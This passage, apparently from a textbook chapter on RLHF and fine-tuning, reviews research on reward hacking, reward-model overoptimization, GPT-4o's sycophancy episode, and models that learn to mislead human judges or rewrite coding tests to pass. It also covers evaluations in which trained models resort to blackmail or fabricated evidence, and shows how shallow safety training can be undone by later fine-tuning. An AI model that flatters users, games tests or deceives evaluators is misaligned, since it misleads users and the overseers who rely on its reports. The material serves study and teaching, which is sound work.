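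Taking the majority choice of several raters for each pair works well against random errors. If three independent raters are each right 75% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time, and with five raters this rises to 90%. But if each rater chooses the safe program only 40% of the time, a majority of three chooses it 35% of the time, which is worse than asking one person.

Sometimes people disagree without anyone being mistaken. Mercor hired comedians from the *Harvard Lampoon*, a student humour magazine, to write jokes and rubrics that would make a model funnier. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Gold that people differ in what they find funny, and that the company needed experts who knew how humour varies from place to place. A reward model trained on the *Lampoon* writers' ratings could predict their taste accurately and still give high scores to jokes that people in Manila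 wouldn't find funny.

### Better instructions, more opinions, or a model as judge

Clearer instructions help when raters disagree about what a good answer is. For InstructGPT's final evaluation, OpenAI told raters to prefer the more truthful and harmless answer in most cases. They could choose the other if it was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the subject was high-stakes, such as medical or legal advice. For borderline cases, Ouyang and colleagues suggested that raters ask which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. This gives raters a common way to weigh the criteria, though they still have to decide what "much" and "slightly" mean. It also gives the person who writes the instructions more influence, so a mistake in them affects every rating. Such a mistake may have caused InstructGPT's excessive hedging.

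Having several people judge the same pair can also expose careless workers. In the example with 75% accuracy, two careful raters agree 62.5% of the time. A careful rater agrees with a random one 50% of the time and with a saboteur only 37.5%, so about a hundred shared comparisons should usually be enough to detect either. But two contractors who copy the same chatbot will agree almost perfectly and look like excellent workers. Someone with an honest minority view may look careless, and dismissing such people makes the remaining group more uniform without making it more accurate.

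Cost is a further obstacle to getting several ratings of each comparison. To save money, OpenAI had most of the comparisons for InstructGPT judged by only one contractor each. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that having several contractors judge more of the comparisons would have helped show where raters disagreed. They also suggest that when a text particularly affects a minority group, raters from that group might deserve more weight. A developer can only do this if it knows who gave each rating and hasn't already averaged the ratings together.

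Specialists avoid some of the errors that other raters share. A doctor, for example, recognises a dangerous dose that most people would miss. But members of a profession can share blind spots too. If a careful judgement takes ten minutes, three specialists at Mercor's average rate cost about $52 per comparison, which is too much for hundreds of thousands of comparisons.

AI feedback is far cheaper than human ratings. The developer writes principles such as "prefer the reply that corrects the user's mistake politely" and gives them to a model, along with a request and two answers. The model's choice replaces a rater's in the training data. Anthropic introduced a version of this in 2022 under the name constitutional AI. A model doesn't become careless as the day goes on, and it can apply a changed principle to all the old comparisons overnight, which would solve the problem of shifting guidelines.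 Fewer strangers would also need to read users' conversations.

But when one model judges every pair, its errors are shared across all the ratings. If the Olmo 3 team had used GPT-4.1 to judge more pairs, for example, the extra ratings would have had the same preference for long answers. The judge also learned how to interpret words like "politely" from its own training, which probably included human ratings. AI feedback thus moves the judgement from many raters to whoever writes the principles and whoever trained the judge. However, a developer can publish written principles, so outsiders can object to a particular sentence, which they can't do with the unstated tastes of 40 contractors.

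## What happens when a model wins approval without doing the task well?

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable, whatever the reason for the score. If a reward model scores a confident tone too highly, a little training may make the answers slightly more confident, and a lot of training may make them confident about everything. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well without doing what the developer wanted the reward to measure. Cursor's Composer did this when it made broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. A model can do this without intending to deceive, because training reinforces a lucky exploit the same way it reinforces a good answer.

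### Summaries that copied the article

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes an early case of this problem. OpenAI trained a model with 774 million parameters to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Raters chose the best of four summaries at a time. After 60,000 of these choices, the model hardly summarised at all. According to the accompanying paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, it copied whole sentences from the source 98% of the time for news and 71% of the time for Reddit posts.

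Raters preferred the model's summaries to ones written by people for 84% of the news articles and 96% of the Reddit posts. But they chose a program that copies the first three sentences over the model 60% of the time for news and 55% for Reddit. The researchers disagreed with their raters and thought the human summaries were accurate and captured the overall message better.

Part of the explanation is that OpenAI had told raters to penalise false statements but not copying, and a copied sentence is usually true. Copying did help with accuracy. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each source, 29 of the model's news summaries and 26 of its Reddit summaries were accurate, up from six of each before this training. A version that first learned from human-written summaries copied much less, but only 20 of its news summaries and 11 of its Reddit summaries were accurate.

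Accuracy can't explain why raters preferred copies to accurate summaries by people, though. OpenAI suspects that raters wanted to work quickly and took the shortcut of choosing summaries that contained copied sentences. The reward model learned to score copying highly, which led the language model to copy. OpenAI was adding new judgements to the training as it ran and needed them within about 30 minutes, so it often noticed a drop in the quality of the judgements only after a run had ended.

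In the same project, OpenAI was training models to continue passages from books in a positive tone when a programming mistake reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured the text raters would have liked least. A reversed reward usually produces gibberish, according to OpenAI, but the mistake also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the text stayed fluent. The instructions told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote only that. The researchers were asleep during the run and found the problem only after it had finished. They suggested that any rater should be able to stop a training run, as a worker at Toyota can stop the assembly line.

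### Why more optimisation can make answers worse

A bug like that is easy to fix once somebody notices it. The copying is harder to prevent because the reward was roughly right, and training on such a reward helps at first.

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to see why the benefit can turn into harm. The developer draws n answers to a request and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. In an invented example, the reward model scores 999 out of 1,000 answers at their true quality, which has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The remaining answer is a broken program with a very persuasive explanation. Its true quality is −3, but the reward model gives it a 10.

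| Answers drawn | Chance of including a broken program | Average score of the chosen answer | Its average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.5 | −0.7 |

With 10 or 100 answers, the broken program seldom appears, and the developer usually gets a better answer than a single draw would give. With 1,000, the broken program usually appears, and when it does, the reward model always scores it highest. The reward model is the same in every row, and a developer who looked only at its scores would see steady improvement.

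Ordinary random errors are less harmful. Suppose that each score is the true quality plus an independent error, that both follow bell curves, and that both average 0. Then the expected quality of an answer is

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If quality and error vary equally, answers that score 2 have an average quality of 1, and the rest of the score is luck. A higher score still means a better answer on average, so errors of this kind slow improvement but don't reverse it.

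Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model is optimised against a real reward model. Paying people to judge so many answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used those labels to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a smaller reward model and checked its answers with the large one.

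The large model's score rose and then fell, while the small models' scores went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the large model's score well:

best-of-n: score = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: score = d(a − b·ln d)

The numbers a and b depend on the small reward model and on the method. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, the score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, and the gain has disappeared by d = 5. For reinforcement learning, the score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the gain disappears at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

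Ordinary random errors can't produce a fall, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the reward models must also have made other kinds of mistake. Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than guessing. Training four times on the same comparisons didn't help, but using four times as many new ones helped substantially.

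The KL penalty made training settle closer to the starting model, but surprisingly, at any given distance the large model's score was the same with or without it. The penalty therefore worked like stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. If it holds more widely, raising β limits how far the score falls after its peak but doesn't raise the peak.

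Methods without a separate reward model, such as DPO, follow a similar curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for the curve in reinforcement learning also described how often GPT-4 preferred answers from models trained with these methods. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse, so the models weren't only exploiting a preference for long answers.

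How far a developer can safely go depends on how many comparisons it has. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit for a simplified case in which the quality of answers follows a bell curve:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the quality, K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that suit a given request. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the request, and the developer learns nothing from them about any other answers. The logarithm appears because the best of N random draws from a bell curve lies at most about σ√(2 ln N) above the average.

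Suppose a developer has M = 300,000 comparisons and p is one in 1,000. Then ln(1 + 2pM) is 6.4, and the gain can't exceed 3.6 standard deviations. Allowing a divergence of more than 6.4 doesn't raise this limit, but it gives training more room to exploit mistakes. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit to only 4.2 standard deviations.

Aouad and colleagues also ran an experiment like Gao's, with newer models and a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. As they increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, the best achievable gain grew about as slowly as the theory predicts. Another slow-growing formula fitted the results for the smallest reward model almost as well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. The pattern held when they added noise that reversed about a third of the labels. They picked answers from a fixed sample instead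 of training a language model, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly real training would reach the limit.

Both experiments used a large reward model's judgments as the ground truth. They therefore measure how poorly another reward model imitates the large one, but not the large model's own mistakes.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the best-known failure of this kind, ChatGPT's users were the judges. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

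This behaviour is called sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode describes it as a model seeking human approval by giving answers that exploit the quirks of the people judging them.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, says the company had wanted to make the model's default personality more intuitive. Its second, longer account, published on 2 May, explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including better use of customers' feedback, the model's memory of earlier chats, and fresher data. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in the reinforcement learning. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

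A useful extra reward can do this if it is given too much weight. Suppose someone asks about a poor business plan. In this example, again with invented numbers, an honest reply scores 1.0 on the primary reward and 0.4 on the thumbs reward, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs reward has half weight, the honest reply scores higher, 1.20 to 1.05. If it has full weight, the flattering reply scores higher, 1.5 to 1.4, and training starts to favour flattery although neither reward has changed.

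OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. Its offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good, but none of the ones required for release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, and the testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style.

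OpenAI had to choose between good test results and its expert testers' vague unease, and it went with the results. That was understandable, but the results were less independent of the training than they looked. The A/B tests count thumbs-up ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn more of them, so a model that had learned to win them by flattery would probably do well in the tests too. The expert testers were the only check that didn't depend on ordinary users' approval or on questions written in advance.

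By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. This reduced much of the harm without retraining. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

Besides letting testers' doubts block a release, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and improve its A/B tests. It said it would treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons not to launch, and would announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. It also planned to give users' long-term satisfaction more weight in its feedback. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, after internal tests found more deception, is at least consistent with the promise to treat deception as a possible reason not to launch.

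OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no measurements, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings rather than the other changes. Sycophancy may also have causes besides human approval. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 became more sycophantic after training on pairs of answers that no person had judged.

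### Wrong answers that people accept

A wrong answer that has become more convincing is harder to notice than flattery aimed at someone else. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training produces such answers.

In the first of two tasks, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people hired through Upwork, all experienced readers, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, the model wrote a program for a difficult problem, and ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run the program and write their own tests. People in both tasks earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after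 reinforcement learning.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. People in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

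| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong judgements, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the models were barely more accurate, but people approved more of their answers. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first row, people were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

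Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained one did it more persuasively. In one example, it supported a wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, and the person judging it cited them as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer separate functions, so people relied on testing it instead of reading it. One of its programs passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its neat layout made the mistake easy to find.

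People spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds instead of 540, and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't being lazier. When Wen and colleagues used the correct answers as the reward, the models got more answers right and misled people far less often when they were wrong, which shows that reinforcement learning by itself wasn't the cause either.

These are strong effects, but I would put less weight on the programming row than on the other two.

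The study's reward only imitated human judgement, and with ten students the rise in errors was barely statistically significant. The models had about 7 billion parameters, and larger ones might get better at the task instead of at seeming right. People with more time might also catch more mistakes, though OpenAI's code reviewers had far more time and still often missed bugs.

Earlier researchers had trained a small program to detect flawed code by reading a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect on a model deliberately trained to write such code, but a similar detector did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' model.

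### Cheating on coding tests

Using tests instead of people to judge a model's work removes the problem of persuasion, but a model that can edit files may be able to edit the tests. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a simple task to study this in *Countdown-Code*. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target, as in 3 × 5 − 2 = 13. It writes its solution in one file, and the test is in another. It can cheat by changing the target to a number it can reach or by rewriting the test so that everything passes. The researchers rewarded the model for passing the test. They also checked each solution against the original problem, but didn't use that check in training.

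The researchers trained eight models directly with reinforcement learning, and only two learned to cheat. They then tried a common preparation, fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 of them, and occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer. The researchers kept the 15,599 solutions that passed the test, as many developers would. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, were cheats that the filter missed because they passed.

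Fine-tuning on these solutions was enough to make some models cheat during later reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B didn't cheat when it went straight to reinforcement learning, but when it was fine-tuned on the solutions first, it cheated on 96.3% of problems in the final evaluation, or 85% when the researchers sampled its answers more randomly. As the models cheated more, they solved fewer problems honestly. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model given the same examples never started cheating.

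The examples probably supplied the first cheats for reinforcement learning to strengthen, and may also have shown the models how to cheat. Qwen2.5-7B cheated almost entirely by rewriting the test, whereas a smaller model that had learned to cheat without examples changed the target. In another experiment, with 2,000 examples per run, models generally began cheating sooner when 10% or 20% of the examples were cheats than when 5% were. Khalifa and colleagues report that cheating also spread to ordinary coding problems such as those in HumanEval, where it meant copying the expected results from the visible tests into the program.

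### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

Cheating on tests may also affect a model's behaviour outside coding. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported this effect in 2025, and Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced it in *Shallow Beliefs* with an open model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. They gave it 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that an honest solution would fail. The instructions hinted that the model could cheat by ending the program before the tests ran or by returning the expected results directly.

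They then put the model in situations unrelated to programming. In one, a company is about to install a monitor that can detect misbehaving AI systems, and the model has information it could use for blackmail to stop the installation. In another, the model is a trading assistant that will gain influence if a human colleague is caught breaking the rules, and it can invent the evidence. An automated auditor tested for eight other kinds of bad behaviour. Misbehaviour rose as the model learned to cheat, but didn't rise in training runs where the model never learned to cheat.

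Jose and Stastny compared three remedies. The simplest was to repair the tests, which left nothing to exploit and kept misbehaviour low. Another was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable, for example that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The model still learned to cheat, but it misbehaved elsewhere about as little as models that had never cheated. This is likely because cheating with permission isn't disobedience, so reinforcing it doesn't reinforce disobedience in general.

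For the third remedy, Jose and Stastny tried to give the model the same idea before reinforcement learning, by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find faults in tests. The model then spoke favourably of cheating, even when challenged, but this was a poor guide to how it would behave after further training. Once it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than a model that had never seen the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. They suspect that the documents strengthened a link between cheating and misbehaviour that the model had already learned.

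The experiment made cheating unusually easy to learn, because no honest solution to the problems passed and the instructions described the exploits. Other results are less alarming. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that learned to cheat on coding tests. It became more deceptive about its tool use, but scored 0% on the study's main test of wider misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny cite another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, in which inoculation prompting brought no measurable benefit.

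Anthropic still used the technique in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to company risk reports cited in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026). The paper also cites evidence that the technique protects only partly against the effects of reward hacking in reinforcement learning, and that a sentence resembling the training instruction can later trigger misbehaviour, even if the sentence means the opposite. Repairing the tests avoids that risk, but developers can repair only the faults they have found.

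## What does fine-tuning damage or fail to remove?

Fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold what a model learned in pretraining. Training a model on conversations or legal documents may therefore make it worse at translation, or more confident than its accuracy justifies. Some unwanted behaviour survives fine-tuning, and training on bad examples from one narrow subject can make a model misbehave on very different subjects.

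### How a model forgets

Many of a language model's weights contribute to many kinds of answer, so an update that improves one kind can make another worse. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

An invented model has three weights, a = 4, b = 6 and c = 1. It answers an old question with a + b, correctly giving 10. It answers a new question with a + c, which gives 5 but should give 9. Training on the new question raises a and c by equal amounts, because both affect the error equally, and stops at a = 6 and c = 3. The new answer is now correct, but the old one has risen to 12. Other weights, such as a = 4, b = 6 and c = 5, would fit both questions, but training did not favor them because the old question was no longer in the data.

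### InstructGPT's losses

Ouyang and colleagues saw this happen to InstructGPT on several public benchmarks, and called it an "alignment tax". The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt contained no worked examples:

| Test | GPT-3 | After SFT | After reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuADv2) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
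| Questions that need counting or arithmetic (DROP) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| Choosing a plausible ending (HellaSwag) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

The last column shows their remedy, which was to keep training the model to predict pretraining text during the reinforcement learning:

objective = average reward − β × KL + γ × average ln π(pretraining text)

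The number γ sets the weight of the old task, and 27.8 worked well at every model size. Strengthening the KL penalty instead did not remove the performance losses on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, even when the researchers raised the penalty's weight, β, to 100 times its usual value. This makes sense because the penalty compares the two models only on answers to customers' requests, which included very little French.

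The amount of pretraining text chosen for this remedy doubled the training time, and Ouyang and colleagues warn that adding the text may also bring back undesirable behavior found in it.

Some of the remaining loss probably came from the form of InstructGPT's answers rather than a loss of ability. SQuADv2 and DROP measure how closely the wording matches a reference answer, so a correct but chatty reply can lose points. With worked examples in the prompt, which show the model what form to use, InstructGPT scored 69.9 on SQuADv2, against 69.8 for GPT-3, and 33.3 on DROP, against 35.3. It still scored about three points lower than GPT-3 on translation.

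### How much current models forget

An average score can hide forgetting, because a model may lose some answers and gain as many others. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compared models question by question, before and after training. They also subtracted the changes that guessing would produce. On questions with k options, they estimate the share that changes from right to wrong by chance as

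chance forgetting = (1 − accuracy before) × (1 − accuracy after) / (k − 1)

Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 four-option questions right before training and 70 right after, but 12 right answers have become wrong and 12 wrong answers have become right. By the formula, chance accounts for 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 = 3%, or three of the 12 lost answers, so the model has forgotten roughly nine even though its average is unchanged.

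Across almost 30 combinations of model and training, forgetting was mostly low to moderate. It was worst for questions about culture and general knowledge, while maths and logic often improved. Models trained on narrow coding data did badly, but for some of them this was mainly because they had stopped following the test's instructions. For example, a model might put its answer inside Python code, where the marking software couldn't find it. Harmon and colleagues saw similar patterns after supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, although a 2026 experiment found that, of the two, only supervised fine-tuning reduced general ability.

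Multiple-choice questions miss other kinds of damage. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models with up to 80 billion parameters on legal or medical material mixed with general data. They measured what each model could do, how it behaved by default and how reliably it followed instructions. After legal training, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on a demanding knowledge test and 0.7% higher on following instructions, but 16.4% lower on working in other languages.

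SFT did the most damage in the experiments. DPO did less, and when it followed SFT it could recover part of the loss. But the models' developers had already post-trained them, so the results apply to a company adapting someone else's chatbot, not to the first fine-tuning of a base model.

The evidence on how model size affects forgetting is contradictory, so a developer can't assume that a bigger model will be safe from it. Harmon and colleagues found that larger models usually forget less, while Thede and colleagues found no consistent pattern. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which forgetting increased as models grew from 1 to 7 billion parameters.

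### Replay and smaller steps

InstructGPT's remedy, called replay, is now the most common defence against forgetting, according to *The Finetuner's Fallacy*. Replay means mixing general data that the model has already seen into later training. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that it significantly reduces forgetting. It can also improve the new skill, perhaps because the general text stops the model from fitting a small set of examples too closely.

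Using a lower learning rate, which moves the weights less at each step, also helps preserve a model's general ability. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters each at different learning rates and compared them once they fitted the new data equally well. Models trained at lower rates had kept more of their general ability.

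Lowering the learning rate makes training longer, though. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) explains that once the rate is low, the number of steps needed is inversely proportional to it, so a tenth of the rate takes ten times as many steps. Replaying pretraining data let the researchers use a high rate without the usual forgetting, so a developer has good reason to keep some of its pretraining data. A company that adapts another developer's model usually can't do this.

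### When more pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which longer pretraining made a model worse after fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the Allen Institute's OLMo-1B, saved at different points in its pretraining, on the same conversations. Before fine-tuning, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, it scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token copy on a test of following instructions and about 2% lower on general benchmarks. Its overall performance was about the same as that of copies pretrained on only 1.5 trillion tokens.

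The researchers' explanation is that longer pretraining makes a model more fragile. When they added equal amounts of random noise to the weights of small models, those with longer pretraining lost more. In a simplified linear model, they could work out why. Learning a pattern of strength σ lowers the original error by σ², but gives the noise something else to damage, which costs cσ, where c depends on the amount of noise. The net change is

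change in error = cσ − σ²

With c = 0.5, learning a strong pattern of σ = 3 lowers the error by 7.5, while learning a weak one of σ = 0.2 raises it by 0.06. Pretraining learns the strong patterns first, so beyond some point each further pattern causes a net increase in error once something disturbs the weights.

The effect did not appear in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for the smaller model. If this ratio determines when the harm begins, many large models are far from that point. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was pretrained on about 170 tokens per parameter. But Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, reached almost 1,900.

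Researchers also disagree about whether the number of tokens is the cause. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, so OLMo-1B's later copies had trained at lower rates as well as on more tokens, as Springer and colleagues acknowledge. Rofin and colleagues argue that the falling rate leaves the model in a "sharp" position, where a small change in the weights causes a large increase in the loss.

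A single weight is enough to see how this could happen. Suppose that the weight is a distance w from its best value and the loss is ½sw², where s is the sharpness. The slope is sw, so a step with learning rate η changes the distance to

new distance = (1 − ηs) × w

The distance shrinks only if the sharpness s is less than 2/η. Training can't settle anywhere sharper than 20 when η = 0.1, but it can settle where the sharpness is almost 200 when η = 0.01. If fine-tuning then moves the weight by 0.1, the loss rises by 0.1 at a sharpness of 20 and by 1 at a sharpness of 200.

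In two real models whose developers held the learning rate constant before lowering it, Rofin and colleagues found that sharpness stayed flat until the rate fell, then rose steeply. In one of them, forgetting jumped at the same time. They say this evidence is convincing but doesn't prove causation. Springer and colleagues' experiments with models of 15 to 90 million parameters complicate the idea that lowering the rate makes models fragile, because every run ended with a learning rate of zero and the longer runs still produced more fragile models. But longer runs also spend more steps at low rates, so the effects of run length and low rates are hard to separate.

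The learning rate may be the more useful explanation for developers because it is easy to change. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, models that kept a constant rate had a higher pretraining loss but did slightly better after SFT than the best of the usual schedules, by 0.3 points with 1 billion parameters and 1.1 points with 8 billion. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), a team that includes several of the researchers who first reported overtraining, used a training method that avoids sharp positions. A short phase of this training on the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 reduced forgetting after maths training by 31%. So the original finding seems to be at least as much a reason to change how pretraining ends as a reason to limit how long it lasts.

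### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Pretraining encourages calibration because a model gets the lowest loss by matching the true frequencies in its text.

In OpenAI's GPT-4 report, the base model's confidence on multiple-choice questions differed from its accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points. After post-training, the average gap was 7.4 points. The two versions did about equally well on exams, so the damage was mostly to how well GPT-4's confidence predicted whether an answer was correct.

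The formula for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty suggests one way this can happen. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 80% and answer B 20%, and answers like A are right 80% of the time. If the reward model scores A 0.5 higher than B and β is 0.25, training multiplies the odds of A by e² = 7.4, from 4 to about 30. The model now gives A a probability of 97%, but answers like A are still right only 80% of the time.

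This damage is partly reversible, because the model still ranks the answers correctly and only exaggerates the differences. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that a single correction, which flattened all the probabilities by the same factor, largely repaired the calibration of an RLHF model. The correction works for multiple-choice questions, where the probabilities are easy to read, but it doesn't help someone reading a confident paragraph in ChatGPT.

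Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute much of the remaining overconfidence to how tests are scored. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses scores best. They propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and telling the model the threshold t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. Cursor's reward for Tab sets a threshold in the same way. A verifiable reward given only for correct answers also encourages guessing. Accuracy alone can hide large differences in how often models answer wrongly. On SimpleQA, OpenAI reported that o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, while the later GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly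 and only 26% wrongly, because it declined to answer about half of them.

### Fewer different answers

Fine-tuning also makes answers more alike. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues found that models trained with RLHF handled unfamiliar kinds of request better than models trained with SFT, but gave much less varied answers.

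Raters may contribute to this by preferring familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, suppose that the reward for an answer is its quality plus α ln π_ref(y), a bonus for answers that the starting model already found likely. Putting this reward into the formula for the best probabilities gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(quality/β)

Suppose the model knows three jokes that people find equally funny, and it tells them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If α/β is 4, training raises each probability to the fifth power before rescaling, and the shares become 92%, 7% and 1%. A slight preference for the familiar is enough to cause this shift, and a weaker KL penalty would make it larger.

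The other jokes are still in the model. When the researchers asked it for several answers with their probabilities, instead of one answer, they got 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety in creative writing. The loss of variety matters most to people who sample many answers, judging by the falling pass@256 scores in Yue and colleagues' experiments.

### New facts and invented ones

A specialist who writes an example answer will often include a fact that the model didn't learn in pretraining. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested how training on such facts affects a model. They sampled a Google model's answers to short factual questions to find out which facts it had already learned, then fine-tuned it on different mixtures of learned and new facts.

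The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones. As it learned the unknown facts, it gave more wrong answers to other questions, including some it could have answered before. Stopping training early avoided most of the harm, because by then the model had learned from the known examples but not the unknown ones.

A likely reason is that each unfamiliar example rewards the model for stating something its weights don't support, and the model learns that habit along with the fact. Javanmard and colleagues found that the best fine-tuning examples are those a model handles poorly, which seems to conflict with this, but their examples all taught one underlying rule, whereas knowing one person's birthplace doesn't help with anyone else's. Experts hired for fine-tuning may therefore be more useful demonstrating a method than supplying facts.

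### Safety training that changes mainly the opening words

Developers also use fine-tuning to make models refuse dangerous requests. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared chat models from Meta and Google with their base models on such requests. The chat and base models' next-token probabilities differed mostly over the first few tokens of the answer.

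Once an answer begins with "I cannot", even a base model will usually complete the refusal, so training can fit its examples by changing only the opening. The dangerous knowledge remains in the weights, and the protection depends on the first few words of the answer. Qi and colleagues also found that further fine-tuning changes the model's predictions most for these early words, which helps explain why later training can weaken refusals even when the new data are harmless.

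Adding examples in which an answer starts badly and then turns into a refusal made the protection more robust. Restricting how far later fine-tuning could change the opening tokens also helped. The experiments used models of about 7 billion parameters from 2023 and 2024, so they don't show how deep the safety training of current models goes.

### Behaviour that survives later training

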